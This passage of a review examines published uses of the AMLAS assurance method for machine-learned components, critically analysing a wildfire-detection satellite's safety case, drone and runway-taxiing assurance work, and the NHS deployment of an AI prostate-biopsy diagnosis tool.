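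The network would still process pictures of excluded land unless something stopped it, and it would be poorly prepared for them because the team's data requirements kept such land out of the training set. One risk is false alarms. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) reports that a different satellite system's detector repeatedly mistook bright, arid land at night and small islands in a dark ocean for fires. In one arid-land example, checks on later passes removed all but the brightest false alarm.

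A similar check might work over Oregon, but it would delay each alert. Ireland and colleagues also plan an "autonomy supervisor", a second set of models that would look for abnormal outputs on board, but the published safety case does not use it.

Excluding small fires fits poorly with the system's aim of catching wildfires early, since every wildfire starts small. FireSat is a newer satellite system whose designers aim to detect much smaller fires, of 5 by 5 metres, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *FireSat satellite captures first wildfire images for global fire monitoring*.

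### Pictures from South America

The development data came from a public set of images taken over South America in 2018 by Landsat-8, a large American satellite. The team selected areas of Chile and Argentina with temperate rainforest, farmland and towns. It added images with large reflective surfaces, which a network might mistake for fire. It also included extra images of fires because most pixels in the original set show no fire.

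The network uses three of the ten spectral bands in the data set's Landsat-8 images, one blue and two short-wave infrared. The labels come from an existing detection formula that uses seven bands and other information about the image, and nobody corrected them by hand. The network's score on these images therefore measures how closely its output matches the formula's, rather than directly measuring how many fires on the ground it finds. The team compared a subset of the labels with visible-light images, found a small level of error, and accepted it as common in large data sets.

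The team required data for combinations of all the conditions in scope. Five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five cloud levels, three times of day and four seasons make 1,800 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues report good variety and balance but do not publish counts. Their Landsat-8 images could not have covered all three times of day. The satellite passes over any given place at nearly the same solar time, around mid-morning, so it has no pictures of the early morning or late afternoon.

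Using a single year of data is another weakness, because fires and vegetation differ from year to year. *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection* (2026), which covers geostationary satellites, uses data from 2022 and 2023 for training and from 2024 for testing. It also describes it as unclear whether earlier learned models for these satellites outperform the existing algorithms, especially on false alarms. The York case leaves a similar question open because it doesn't compare its network with a conventional formula running on the same satellite.

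### The choice of model and a generous threshold

The team chose U-Net, an established pixel-labelling network that other researchers had already used on fires. The first version worked on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. The team then split the images into smaller tiles, which gave the network more examples of fires cut off by a tile's edge, and adjusted the network's layers to match.

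Training minimised the sum of two measures of error. Binary cross-entropy compares the predicted probability of fire with the label at each pixel. Because most pixels show no fire, a network can do fairly well on that measure while missing small fires. The second measure, Dice loss, corrects for this:

Dice loss = 1 − 2 × overlap / (predicted fire area + labelled fire area).

The sum of the two measures gave better results than either alone. The team also compared two training algorithms and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, from 0.1 to 0.01. These are reasonable engineering choices, but the published account of them doesn't cover how many false alarms would be worth accepting to avoid one missed fire.

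For the internal test, the team ran the network on 1,000 labelled tiles and calculated intersection over union, the measure of overlap used for SMIRK's boxes, separately for fire and non-fire pixels. The average of the two was 0.93. After looking at the scores, the team chose thresholds for counting errors. A tile counted as a missed fire if its fire score was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if its non-fire score was below 0.99.

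The second threshold sounds strict but isn't. A tile has 2,304 pixels. If it contains no fire and the network wrongly marks k pixels, the score for non-fire is

(2,304 − k) / 2,304,

which stays above 0.99 until k reaches 24. The network could invent a fire of 23 pixels, about two hectares, without registering a false alarm. That is more than twice the size at which the team classes a real fire as large. The reported result of no false alarms in 1,000 tiles is therefore weak evidence.

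In the same test, the network missed eight fires, which Hawkins and colleagues report as a detection rate of 99.2%. They divided by all 1,000 tiles, including any without a fire, so the true rate may be lower. It would still meet the 95% target if at least 160 tiles contained fire. However, Ireland and colleagues report a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 99.2% for what appears to be the same network. That would mean it missed no fires but raised some false alarms, the reverse of the result in the safety case. One of the publications has probably swapped the two types of error, which are linked to different hazards.

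### What the independent testers found

People from another organisation collected the verification images, and the developers did not know which ones contained fires. This made verification more independent than in the SMIRK study. The testers looked for difficult cases in five places, each representing a type of land: New Zealand for rainforest, North Dakota for farmland, Greater Tokyo for cities, southern New England for industry and the Canadian prairies for grassland.

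The network failed on every urban image, producing many false detections. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for urban areas. They do not connect this failure with a fault they had noted in the training data, where the formula sometimes labelled intense heat in towns as fire. The network may have learned this mistake. AMLAS worked as it should here, because independent testing exposed a serious failure and the record of the data points to a likely cause.

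Outside the cities, one image failed because the mask did not line up with the fire. The team had not found the reason when it published.

The successful results cover only part of the requirement. The testers chose fires whose longest dimension was either under 30 metres, which the operating domain excludes, or over 100 metres. They chose no verification images to show fires between those sizes, although two of the three size classes in scope lie entirely within that range. They also found their fires through FIRMS, so the images are biased towards fires that an existing service can already detect. The International Fire and Safety Journal reports that FireSat's first images included a small roadside fire in Oregon that other satellites had missed. Selecting fires through FIRMS would leave out fires of this kind.

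There were also few images. Five land types, two fire sizes and three levels of cloud give 30 combinations with a fire, 24 of them outside cities. If the testers used one image for each combination, they could not have confirmed a detection rate of 95%. Confirming that rate at the usual 95% confidence level takes at least 59 fires, even with no misses.

Formal verification could supplement testing at this stage. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes another project, which attempts to verify an airborne wildfire detector made by Elbit Systems. The researchers want to prove that if the detector recognises a fire, it will still recognise it when the fire becomes more intense. Such a proof could support a claim about conditions between the ones tested, but the work was still in progress.

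### One branch of the argument

The team drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The branch on missed fires runs as follows:

1. The component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment. One of these is to identify 95% of the fires that the camera captures. The claim assumes that the engineers derived the requirements correctly.
2. The ML safety requirements are correct, and the network satisfies them. The comparison with FIRMS supports the first half.
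3. The network satisfies both the performance requirements and the robustness requirement.
4. The verification was independent of development, and the network met the requirements on the verification data. The separate organisation that collected the images is the evidence of independence.
5. The test results, an explanation of what they show, and an argument that the images were sufficient support the claim about performance.

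The urban results contradict step 3, whose robustness requirement includes urban land. The team proposes to record cities as a limitation of use, which would change the environment named in step 1. The satellites would still pass over towns, so someone would have to block alerts from built-up areas or tell the fire service to distrust them. Either measure would weaken the system where a wildfire endangers the most people.

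### A simulated pass over Oregon

Developers cannot test a satellite in orbit before launching it. Ireland, who led the project, explains that a realistic test needs a simulation that links the satellite's orbit and movements to what its camera would see. He expects the approach to help in other hard-to-reach places, such as the deep sea and nuclear sites.

The team tested the software on a Unibap iX5-100, a development kit for space computers. The network took 3.57 seconds to process a picture, and the whole chain from picture to alert took 4.84 seconds. A new picture arrives every five seconds, which leaves 0.16 seconds to spare. Ireland and colleagues consider this sufficient, but they give only one figure for the whole chain. If it is an average, some pictures may take longer than five seconds and delay the next.

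The images again came from Landsat-8, this time of Oregon on a day in September 2020 with exceptionally many fires. The team had planned to compare the alerts with FIRMS, but the FIRMS satellite had observed the area at a different time from Landsat-8, and the fires had changed. The team therefore judged the results by eye, using a display that shows active fire as bright blue. Duller blues were ambiguous, so the team counted errors by three standards.

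| Standard | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections in the pass. Even by the critical standard, it missed fewer than 1% of fires, which supports the 95% target for fires that a person can see in the same bands.

The false alarms are harder to accept. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the moderate count meets the limit of 52 a month and that the critical count misses it "marginally". But the critical count is 96, nearly double the limit, and all three counts come from one pass. A second pass like it would take even the moderate count over the limit. Multiplying these counts by the number of passes in a month would be unfair, because most days have fewer fires, but one pass is not enough to show that the system meets a monthly limit. As a share of detections, the moderate count is about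 3% and the critical count about 10%, compared with about 1% for FIRMS.

The switch to visual inspection also left the location requirement without its planned test, a comparison with FIRMS to check that the whole processing chain mapped fires in the right place.

### What the case assumes about orbit and the ground

The team measured the network's errors on Landsat-8 images and the software's speed on the development kit. They assumed that a camera small enough for a CubeSat would produce images similar to those from Landsat-8, which weighed more than two tonnes at launch. Launch vibration, radiation and ageing could affect the camera, and engineers cannot inspect it in orbit. The simulation used good images from another satellite, so it provides little evidence about such faults.

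Some errors could be corrected in orbit, because the mission design includes checking alerts against other sources after they are sent and updating the software where necessary. These checks come too late to stop a false alert, and because contact with the ground is intermittent, a faulty network could keep running for some time.

Stage 6 is the least developed part of the case. The top claim relies on an argument about deployment, but Hawkins and colleagues present only the integration tests and put off developing the argument further until the system is closer to deployment. They do not provide the erroneous behaviour log that the 2021 guidance required, and they leave changes during operation to future work. The case follows all six stages, but it isn't complete in the way they claim.

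An alert helps only if the fire service acts on it. The service weighs each alert against the number of other fires and the distance to its crews, and may check with observers on the ground. Such checks could catch false alarms, which would make the network's errors less harmful than the raw counts suggest. They are less likely to help with a missed fire, because no alert prompts anyone to look. The team leaves the fire service's response to the safety case for the whole system, which it did not publish with this one.

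### The authors as their own test subjects

Everyone who judged whether AMLAS had worked in the wildfire study had a reason to hope that it had. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme produced the method and paid for the study. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* identifies the foundation as the programme's funder. Craft Prospect also had an interest in a good result, since it is turning the on-board software into a product with support from the European Space Agency. Hawkins and colleagues state that they developed AMLAS, and there is nothing improper about the arrangement.

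The authors' involvement helps because they know what each artefact is for, so other teams can use the case as a worked example of how to fill in the patterns. They can also describe the difficulties from experience. Hawkins considers the hardest parts to be specifying the right safety requirements and showing that the data are sufficient, and the wildfire case is weakest in those two areas.

The failures of the method's authors are more informative than their successes, which are weak evidence that other teams could do the same. An outside team that leaves a gap may have misunderstood the guidance, but Hawkins and Picardi can hardly have misunderstood their own. Yet their case uses a national limit for one state, sets thresholds chosen after looking at the scores, and claims balanced data without publishing counts. Each of these has a written rationale, as the argument patterns require.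 AMLAS makes a team write down its reasons, which lets readers find the flaws, but a team can complete a pattern with poor reasons.

The reported benefits also come from inside the project. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* reports that the team found the AMLAS artefacts valuable for communicating with customers and partners and for building trust in the component. That is useful to a company selling satellite software, but it is the team's impression, and trust in a component is not the same as its safety.

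The publications also don't separate York's contribution from Craft Prospect's or record how many hours either spent. Craft Prospect could supply better evidence, because it intends to reuse its software for other missions, such as agricultural monitoring. If its engineers wrote the next safety case without York, and assessors from outside both organisations reviewed it, the result would show whether the method works without its authors.

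## Unmanned aircraft, and uses reported only in part

A search to October 2026 found no published application of AMLAS to an unmanned aircraft. The search did not separately cover collision avoidance or runway detection, so it may have missed one in those areas. York's lists contain none. Paterson and colleagues and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy give only one aerospace example, the wildfire satellite.

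York has worked on several drone projects, one of which had an AMLAS author on the team. The published accounts of these projects mention either methods other than AMLAS or no method at all.

### Drones assured by other methods

*ASUMI*, by Hodge, Lewinska and two colleagues, including AMLAS co-author Richard Hawkins, describes a drone for inspecting underground mines. GPS does not work underground, and the pilot may lose the radio signal, in which case the drone has to retrace its path and land by itself. The team identified three hazards in this return flight: the drone may damage an object or surface by flying too close to it, damage itself in a collision, or start a fire or explosion. The team did not list injury to a miner as a separate hazard, although it wanted to protect mine workers and included people as obstacles in its simulation.

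The safety case draws on laboratory tests with a small drone and on a simulation with two mine models, but Hodge and colleagues give no test results. They followed SACE, York's guidance on assuring a whole autonomous system in a complex environment. Paterson and colleagues name SACE as guidance to combine with AMLAS. The *ASUMI* account does not mention a machine-learned component in the return-to-home module, so there may have been nothing to apply AMLAS to.

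Other work from York could supply parts of an AMLAS case. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) proposes a way to generate varied test situations for a mine drone and detect safety violations as it flies. A team could use something similar for its verification or integration tests. *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) discusses what makes such drones hard to assure.

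*A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone* (Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos, 2024) links a battery monitor to the drone's safety case. It uses a dialectic argument, which sets out challenges to a claim alongside the support for it. If the monitor reports reduced confidence in the battery, the argument shows which safety claims are in doubt. This is close to what AMLAS stage 6 needs, but the monitor checks the battery, not the output of a learned model.

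A drone inspection project at an airport relied mainly on controlling the flight for safety. The University of York's *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)* reports that the team derived its safety objectives from SORA, a method for assessing the risk of a particular drone operation. *SORA Methodology for Multi-UAS Airframe Inspections in an Airport* describes a trial in which two drones photographed opposite sides of an aircraft. The drones shared their positions, an onboard system monitored the flight path, and a pilot followed at a safe distance, ready to take over. With that much supervision, a software error is less dangerous, and a detailed safety case for any one component matters less.

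Landing-site selection would suit AMLAS better. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), a neural network labels the ground in the drone's camera images, and other software looks for a safe landing zone among the labelled areas. Three monitors then check whether the result is reliable. The hazard is clear, since a drone that chooses wrongly could land on a busy road, and the learned component has a well-defined task. The requirements specify where a drone may land and how to test it, and they include run-time monitoring of complex learned components.

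Aviation also has its own frameworks for machine learning. In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess an AI aid that helps line an aircraft up with a runway. They base their argument on Overarching Properties, an approach to assurance built on a few general properties that a system must have. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, addresses objectives set by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). AMLAS may be missing from this literature because a team that wants permission to fly has good reason to organise its evidence around its regulator's framework.

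That may change in British military aviation. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, lists AMLAS and EASA's AI roadmap as guidance that applicants may consider when seeking certification for an aircraft with machine learning. But a military certification file is unlikely to become public.

### Denney and Pai on taxiing

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) is the closest aviation work to AMLAS stage 6. It concerns an uncrewed aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. Denney and Pai use their own form of safety case and their own software, AdvoCATE, and do not follow the six AMLAS stages, so the work is not an AMLAS application.

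An earlier publication gives more detail about the aircraft. According to Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, a camera on the wing sends images to a neural network of about 100 layers. The network estimates two quantities:

- **Cross-track error** is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline.
- **Heading error** is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's.

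A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft should stay within two metres of the centreline, a limit the industrial partners obtained from professional pilots. The hazard is that the aircraft strays beyond this limit and then runs off the side of the runway.

In service, the aircraft has only the network's estimate of its position, and that estimate may be wrong. Asaadi and colleagues therefore built a second model that calculates the probability that the true error is below two metres. It combines the current image, the network's recent estimates and the likely previous position. The researchers also added a detector for unfamiliar images, because their earlier work had shown that such images could cause errors in the network's estimates. When the detector flags an image, the model stops relying on the camera.

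They built and tested the model with a commercial flight simulator, which supplied the aircraft's true position. The simulations covered clear and overcast weather between 7:30 a.m. and 2 p.m. Denney and Pai set their 2024 example in harder conditions, with low visibility on a wet runway at dusk and a speed of 25 knots. The simulator results therefore do not show that the monitor works in the conditions of the later safety case.

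The 2024 design has four barriers to stop the aircraft leaving its permitted strip: run-time monitoring, redundancy, a failover for the controller, and a failover that disengages the learned perception when the aircraft's position deviates too far. If all four fail, emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft runs off the runway.

### Counting failures in service

Denney and Pai focus mainly on "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows. In their example, an operator increases the delay before the perception failover acts so that aircraft can clear the runway faster. The monitor still counts failures by the original rule and records four failures in ten taxi runs.

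They then update the estimate of how reliably the failover works:

new estimate = (successes in testing + successes in service) / (tests + runs in service).

The failover had succeeded in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Six successes in ten more runs bring the total to 30 of 42, or 71%. Denney and Pai revise the estimate of how often the centreline markings are obscured, and feed both figures into a model of how the aircraft could leave the runway. In a second step, the operator also delays emergency braking.

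| | Before service | After the failover is relaxed | After braking is also relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception failover works | 75% | 71% | 71% |
| Markings are obscured | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Aircraft runs off the runway, per 100,000 taxi runs | 1.6 | 2.4 | 24 |

After the first change, the risk has risen by half but is still in the "low" category. After the second, it is 15 times the starting figure, even if no aircraft has left the runway. A team that counted only accidents would probably see no difference, because even at the highest rate it should expect only one accident in about 4,000 runs.

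These figures are illustrative and do not come from a real aircraft. They are also slightly inconsistent. Denney and Pai assume that the starting risk meets the target, and they give one accident per million taxi runs as an example of a target. If a tenth of all runs take place in these conditions, that target allows at most one accident per 100,000 such runs, which the starting figure of 1.6 already exceeds.

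A more practical problem is that the counting rule treats every run without a recorded failure as a success, even when the markings were clear and the failover wasn't needed. If the failover was needed only on the four runs when it failed, it had no successes in service, and the estimate should be 24/36, or 67%. A real monitor would have to record each time the failover was needed as well as each time it failed.

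Ten runs are also too few for a useful alarm. Denney and Pai suggest a limit of two failures in ten. A failover that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-run samples, while one that had worsened to 60% would stay within it in 17%. More runs would help, but the formula responds slowly when the test record is long. With 320 tests instead of 32 and the same success rate, the four failures would lower the estimate only from 75% to 74.5%. Denney and Pai recommend following the trend in risk over time, which should reveal a gradual decline sooner than a fixed category.

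### What this adds to stage 6

Stage 6 covers deployment assumptions such as the 5% estimate for obscured markings. Denney and Pai show how a team could measure the actual figure in service and calculate how a change in it would affect the risk of an accident. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to design such monitoring, so the method would fill a gap in the guidance.

Stage 6 also requires a response while the aircraft is moving. Denney and Pai distinguish this from their own calculation, which updates the risk between taxi runs. The 2020 monitor is meant for use during a run, when a falling probability could trigger one of the recovery actions. An AMLAS team would need both kinds of monitoring. It would also need test results for the failovers and brakes, because the 2024 publication specifies these barriers but does not report how well they worked on an aircraft.

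AdvoCATE can already import data from simulations or sensors and mark in red any indicator that misses its limit. Denney and Pai call this implementation preliminary. It uses single best estimates and ignores their uncertainty, which is large with ten runs.

### Company statements and conference talks

Companies report some uses of AMLAS without publishing a safety case. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy page, Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect says the company first applied AMLAS to the simulated wildfire mission and is now using it in work on other autonomous space technologies. He doesn't name these technologies or say which AMLAS stages the company carried out for them, and no safety case or data for them has been found.

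Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at the defence company Thales, gave a talk about naval cameras and other electro-optic sensors. The summary in UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) describes the company's assurance as aligned with AMLAS and stricter when humans have less control. It also mentions two methods for finding hazards, one from the field of ISO 21448, the standard that SMIRK's developers used. "Aligned" could mean that Thales carried out the six stages or that it compared its existing process with them. The summary contains no data, requirements or argument that would show which.

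York's 2025 brochure also carries an endorsement from the company Luffy AI. This is evidence that the method appeals to a user, but readers would need the underlying artefacts to learn anything about a product's safety.

Craft Prospect's statement is evidence that the company found AMLAS practical enough to use again, which is more persuasive than praise after a single trial. The Thales talk suggests that engineers outside the published studies know the method and think it could be used alongside their own. But companies that tried AMLAS and gave up have little reason to announce it, and York has little reason to publish their views, so the statements cannot show how often teams succeed.

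They also cannot show that a finished argument would survive review. A company statement about SMIRK would probably have reported that the component met all its requirements and left out the counts that revealed its failures to detect the road worker. The sepsis team's study is partial, but its published data make it more useful for judging AMLAS than a complete safety case that nobody outside the company can read.

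A prototype tool from York runs in Microsoft Visio and guides a team through the AMLAS activities. It builds the safety case automatically as the team adds its artefacts, and shows how much remains to be done. The tool can help a company finish a safety case, but it also makes it easy to overlook that somebody still has to judge the evidence.

Companies may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the fear of liability that SMIRK's partners expressed. They could still let an independent assessor examine the full case and publish the assessor's findings, including any claims the assessor rejected.

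## A system in clinical use: AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis

Among the systems with a published AMLAS application, only Paige Prostate Suite has helped to diagnose real patients. This commercial product from the New York company Paige assists pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue, with prostate biopsies. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analyses its introduction at an NHS hospital. The team included Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli from York, three people from Oxford and two from Paige.

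Paterson and colleagues count this study as an application of AMLAS, but the study cites AMLAS only as related work and follows four steps of its own: map the clinical workflow, identify hazards, rate the risks and write a safety case. It is therefore good evidence about the problems of deployment, but weak evidence about how well the AMLAS instructions work.

### What the pathologist sees

A doctor takes thin cores of tissue from the prostate with a needle. The laboratory slices and stains them, then scans the slides. The pathologist decides whether the patient has cancer and, if so, how aggressive it looks. Pathologists usually use the Gleason score, which adds the grade of the most common growth pattern to the highest grade among the other patterns, for example 3 + 4 = 7. A newer scale sorts the scores into five Grade Groups. The grade helps doctors choose between treatment and active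 surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer and delaying treatment. Grading is subjective, and pathologists often disagree.

The suite analyses each scanned slide before the pathologist writes the report. Its detection model labels the slide as suspicious or not. If the slide is suspicious, the model marks the most suspicious point, and a tissue map fogs out everything the model classifies as harmless. A second model then suggests a Gleason score and estimates the length and percentage of tumour. For any other slide, the pathologist sees only a message that the software found no suspicious tissue. These results stay hidden until the pathologist clicks an "AI button", and the pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

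Paige trained the detection model on slides labelled only with the reported diagnosis. The labels did not show where on a slide the cancer was, so the map may be prone to errors.

The US regulator has approved only the detection model, and only for checking a diagnosis the pathologist has already made. The British and European approvals also cover the grading model and allow pathologists to consult the detection model while making a diagnosis.

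### From a staged study to routine work

The hospital was one of three in Articulate Pro, a study that Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, describe as the first of its kind in several hospitals. It covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI, and collected data for about two years from June 2022. The hospitals introduced the software in stages:

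1. Pathologists reported 564 cases without AI, as a baseline.
2. In a short pilot, they learned to use the software.
3. At two hospitals, they completed 386 reports without AI, then looked at its output and resolved any important disagreement before signing.
4. At all three, they reported 604 cases with the AI available from the start.

Articulate Pro had a trial registration number but did not randomise patients. It evaluated a product already in use for patient care. At least two of the hospitals have since adopted the AI for routine diagnosis, and the third was considering it.

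### Eight hazards

Jia and the team looked for hazards using SHARD, a method that applies guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect" to each flow of information. Clinicians, machine learning specialists and safety engineers then used their judgement to rate each hazard.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suite fails to flag a slide with cancer | Low | Significant | Moderate |
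| It flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It flags the right slide but points to benign tissue | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| The map marks only part of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The map marks all the cancer and some benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| The map marks only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| The suggested grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
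| The output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

"Significant" means death or permanent harm. The ratings take existing controls into account, but not the pathologist's ability to catch an error.

Some controls apply to the tool, which processes only prostate needle biopsies with the right stain and adequate image quality, and displays an error message if it fails. Others apply to its users, who must train on examples of its mistakes, make the final decision themselves and work without AI if the output is late. None of the controls sets a maximum error rate, so a hospital can measure how often the tool misses cancer but can't tell whether that rate is low enough.

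### An under-marked map, worked through

Paterson and colleagues report that deployment revealed hazards that had not been identified during design, which led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis behind stage 1. In their example, the suite correctly flags a slide as cancerous, but the slide's map leaves out part of the cancer.

Suppose a 10 mm core contains 6 mm of cancer, and the map misses 3 mm of it. The suite calculates tumour length and percentage from the map, so it reports 3 mm and 30% instead of 6 mm and 60%. Doctors consider the extent of a tumour when they decide whether surveillance is suitable, so this error could affect their decision.

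The team rated the severity as minor because extent matters less than the diagnosis or the grade. But the suite also uses the map to calculate how much of the tumour has each Gleason pattern. If the core contains 3.5 mm of pattern 4 and 2.5 mm of pattern 3, the correct score is 4 + 3. If the hidden 3 mm is all pattern 4, the visible part would be scored 3 + 4, which is one Grade Group lower. For one Articulate Pro patient, surveillance was an option in Grade Group 2 but would not have been in Grade Group 3. A pathologist who examines the whole slide can correct the errors in extent and grade, but one who looks mainly at the unfogged area may miss them.

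The team added no new control for this hazard. It relies on Paige's testing, on training that covers this kind of error and on the instruction that the pathologist decides. The tissue map is a control that reduces the risk from a different hazard, a pointer on benign tissue. In an earlier study of the software without the map, one pathologist correctly identified cancer, saw that the pointer was on benign tissue, and changed the diagnosis to benign. The map should prevent this by showing every suspicious area. It did so for one patient in the hospital. The pointer was on benign tissue, but the map showed the cancer, an area 0.6 mm long, along with some benign tissue.

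The safeguard against one hazard introduced three others, one for each way the map can be wrong. The same detection model produces both the pointer and the map, so the safeguard is not independent of the fault it guards against. If both mark only benign tissue, the pathologist has a correct warning but sees nothing to support it, and is in much the same position as the one who abandoned a correct diagnosis. The team rated a map that marks only benign tissue as a minor risk.

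An analyst with the guidewords and a picture of the map could probably have listed under-marking as a hazard before deployment. Jia and colleagues describe it as a more precise version of a general hazard already in Paige's records, incorrect measurement or grading of cancer. They illustrate four of the eight hazards with real patients, but not this one.

The hospital's computer systems provide a better example. The hospital did not want the suite to have access to patients' identities, so its software removes them before sending slides for analysis and matches the results to patients afterwards. Paige could hardly have known that this hospital would require this. A mistake could attach one patient's result to another, so the hospital's IT specialists built "contextual launch", which creates a unique link to each patient's results in the laboratory's records. The team judged that the new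 control roughly offset the new risk.

### Error rates in the hospitals

Before the NHS study, the main evidence came from tests on stored slides. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes one validation in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies and AI raised the share of cancers they found from 88.7% to 96.6%.

Browning and colleagues report how often the suite's output conflicted with the final report on a whole case. The table below adds up their figures for the hospitals. A positive case is one with cancer or with ASAP, a small area that looks suspicious but does not prove cancer.

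| | Pathologist reported first | AI available from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases in which the AI flagged nothing | 11 of 321 (3.4%) | 6 of 477 (1.3%) |
| Benign cases in which the AI flagged something | 22 of 65 (34%) | 13 of 127 (10%) |

Only two of the 17 missed cases were cancer, out of 744 cancer cases. The other 15 were ASAP, which Paige did not train the model to recognise.

These figures depend on the final report being correct, and the pathologists had seen the AI's output before they signed that report. If the AI and the pathologist both missed a cancer, the case counts as a correct negative. Browning and colleagues did not use an expert panel to establish the true diagnosis because it would have delayed patients' results.

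The fall in false alarms is hard to interpret for the same reason. At one hospital, the AI flagged 16 of 39 benign cases when pathologists reported first, but 7 of 67 when they could see its output from the start. The researchers think the small number of benign cases most likely explains the difference, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Pathologists may have shifted their diagnoses towards the AI's output, but the hospital's overall mix of diagnoses hardly changed from the baseline, which is evidence against a large shift.

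In the 386 cases where pathologists reported first, the AI led them to change 21 reports (5.4%). They changed the diagnosis in two and the Grade Group in 19. A board of specialists judged that five of the 21 changes (1.3% of the 386 cases) could have affected the patient's care.

It is unclear how much the AI contributed to these changes. In 10 of the 19 regraded cases, the final grade was not the one the AI had suggested. In two of those, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3 and the AI had suggested 4, but the final report gave 2. Second opinions were probably responsible for much of the change. The study had no comparison group in which pathologists sought second opinions on a similar share of cases without AI.

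### The ratings against the figures

The safety case was written without measured frequencies for its hazards, a limitation it acknowledges. The Articulate Pro results now allow a rough check.

In the safety case, the team rates a difference in grade as "medium" probability, meaning it can happen but not frequently. Among the cancers that pathologists graded before seeing the AI's output, the Grade Groups differed in 66 of 183 cases at one hospital and 48 of 98 at another, or 41% overall. That rate fits the definition of "high" much better. On the team's scale, high probability and moderate severity make a major risk, which is unacceptable without mitigation.

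The rating for false alarms is also questionable. The AI flagged 18% of all benign cases. One falsely flagged slide is enough to flag a case, and a case has about nine slides, so the rate per slide may be only about 2%. The team's scale doesn't define "low" or "medium" numerically, so 2% could be either, but "medium" would again make the risk major.

These results don't show that the suite is dangerous, because pathologists also disagree with each other about grades, and the safety case deliberately calls the AI's grade "discrepant" instead of wrong. The larger problem is that the rating method combines the chance that the AI makes an error with the harm it would cause if it reached the patient, but leaves out how often pathologists let errors through. The sepsis researchers estimated that rate in a simulated ward, but neither prostate study did.

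### Reliance on the AI

Jia and colleagues did not study over-reliance on the system because it was at an early stage of clinical use. They accept that pathologists could come to trust it too much, and that repeated agreement with it might make them less careful. They argue that researchers should assess this in real clinical work, not in simulation. Their main safeguard is to hide the output until the pathologist clicks the AI button, but a pathologist can do this before examining the slide.

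Eight of the 11 pathologists in Articulate Pro answered the final survey. They ranked the AI's support for a benign diagnosis, when it flags nothing, as its most useful function, and all eight were confident that such cases would usually prove benign. However, when pathologists reported first, 11 of the 54 cases without a flag were not benign.

One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an extra stain, a test that helps to distinguish cancer from benign tissue. Because the pathologist knew that the AI would check the slide next, they initially reported the case as benign instead. The AI flagged the area, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer.

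The same stain is one of the safety case's controls against missed cancers and false alarms. With AI available from the start, the share of cases in which pathologists ordered the stain fell from 39% to 24% at one hospital, from 26% to 14% at another and from 40% to 21% at the third. Browning and colleagues count this as a benefit and attribute it to greater certainty. Ordering fewer stains saves work, but if pathologists skip the stain because the AI's result reassured them, it cannot catch the AI's mistakes in those cases. The safety case should explain why the remaining tests are enough.

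Browning and colleagues recommend that pathologists continue to examine all the tissue on every slide. They also call for audits, training and continuous monitoring.

### Evidence the hospital has, and evidence only Paige has

The safety case's top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the suite in the hospital. The claims below it cover missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect output and delays. None of the lowest-level claims has evidence yet. The diagram marks them all as still to be developed, with evidence to come from the wider evaluation and the local clinical safety teams.

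Those teams can't supply the evidence for many of these claims on their own. The main control on the models is Paige's own testing and validation. Only Paige has the full training data, the development records and the complete list of hazards it submitted to regulators, which is much longer than the one in the article, so it holds most of the evidence for AMLAS stages 2 to 5. The team could compare hazards before and after deployment because two of its members worked for Paige. A hospital that only buys the product may not have the same access.

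Unlike Paige, the hospital has evidence about how slides reach the suite, how results return to the right patient, and whether pathologists have completed their training. It can also record disagreements between pathologists and the AI, how colleagues resolved them, and what happened to the patient's treatment.

Collecting that evidence takes time. One of the three hospitals reported only 11 cases in the third stage of the study because of the detailed data entry and mandatory checks. The study also did not systematically record technical failures, although late output is one of the eight hazards. It excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because of problems with the AI platform, but this only partly shows how often the technology failed.

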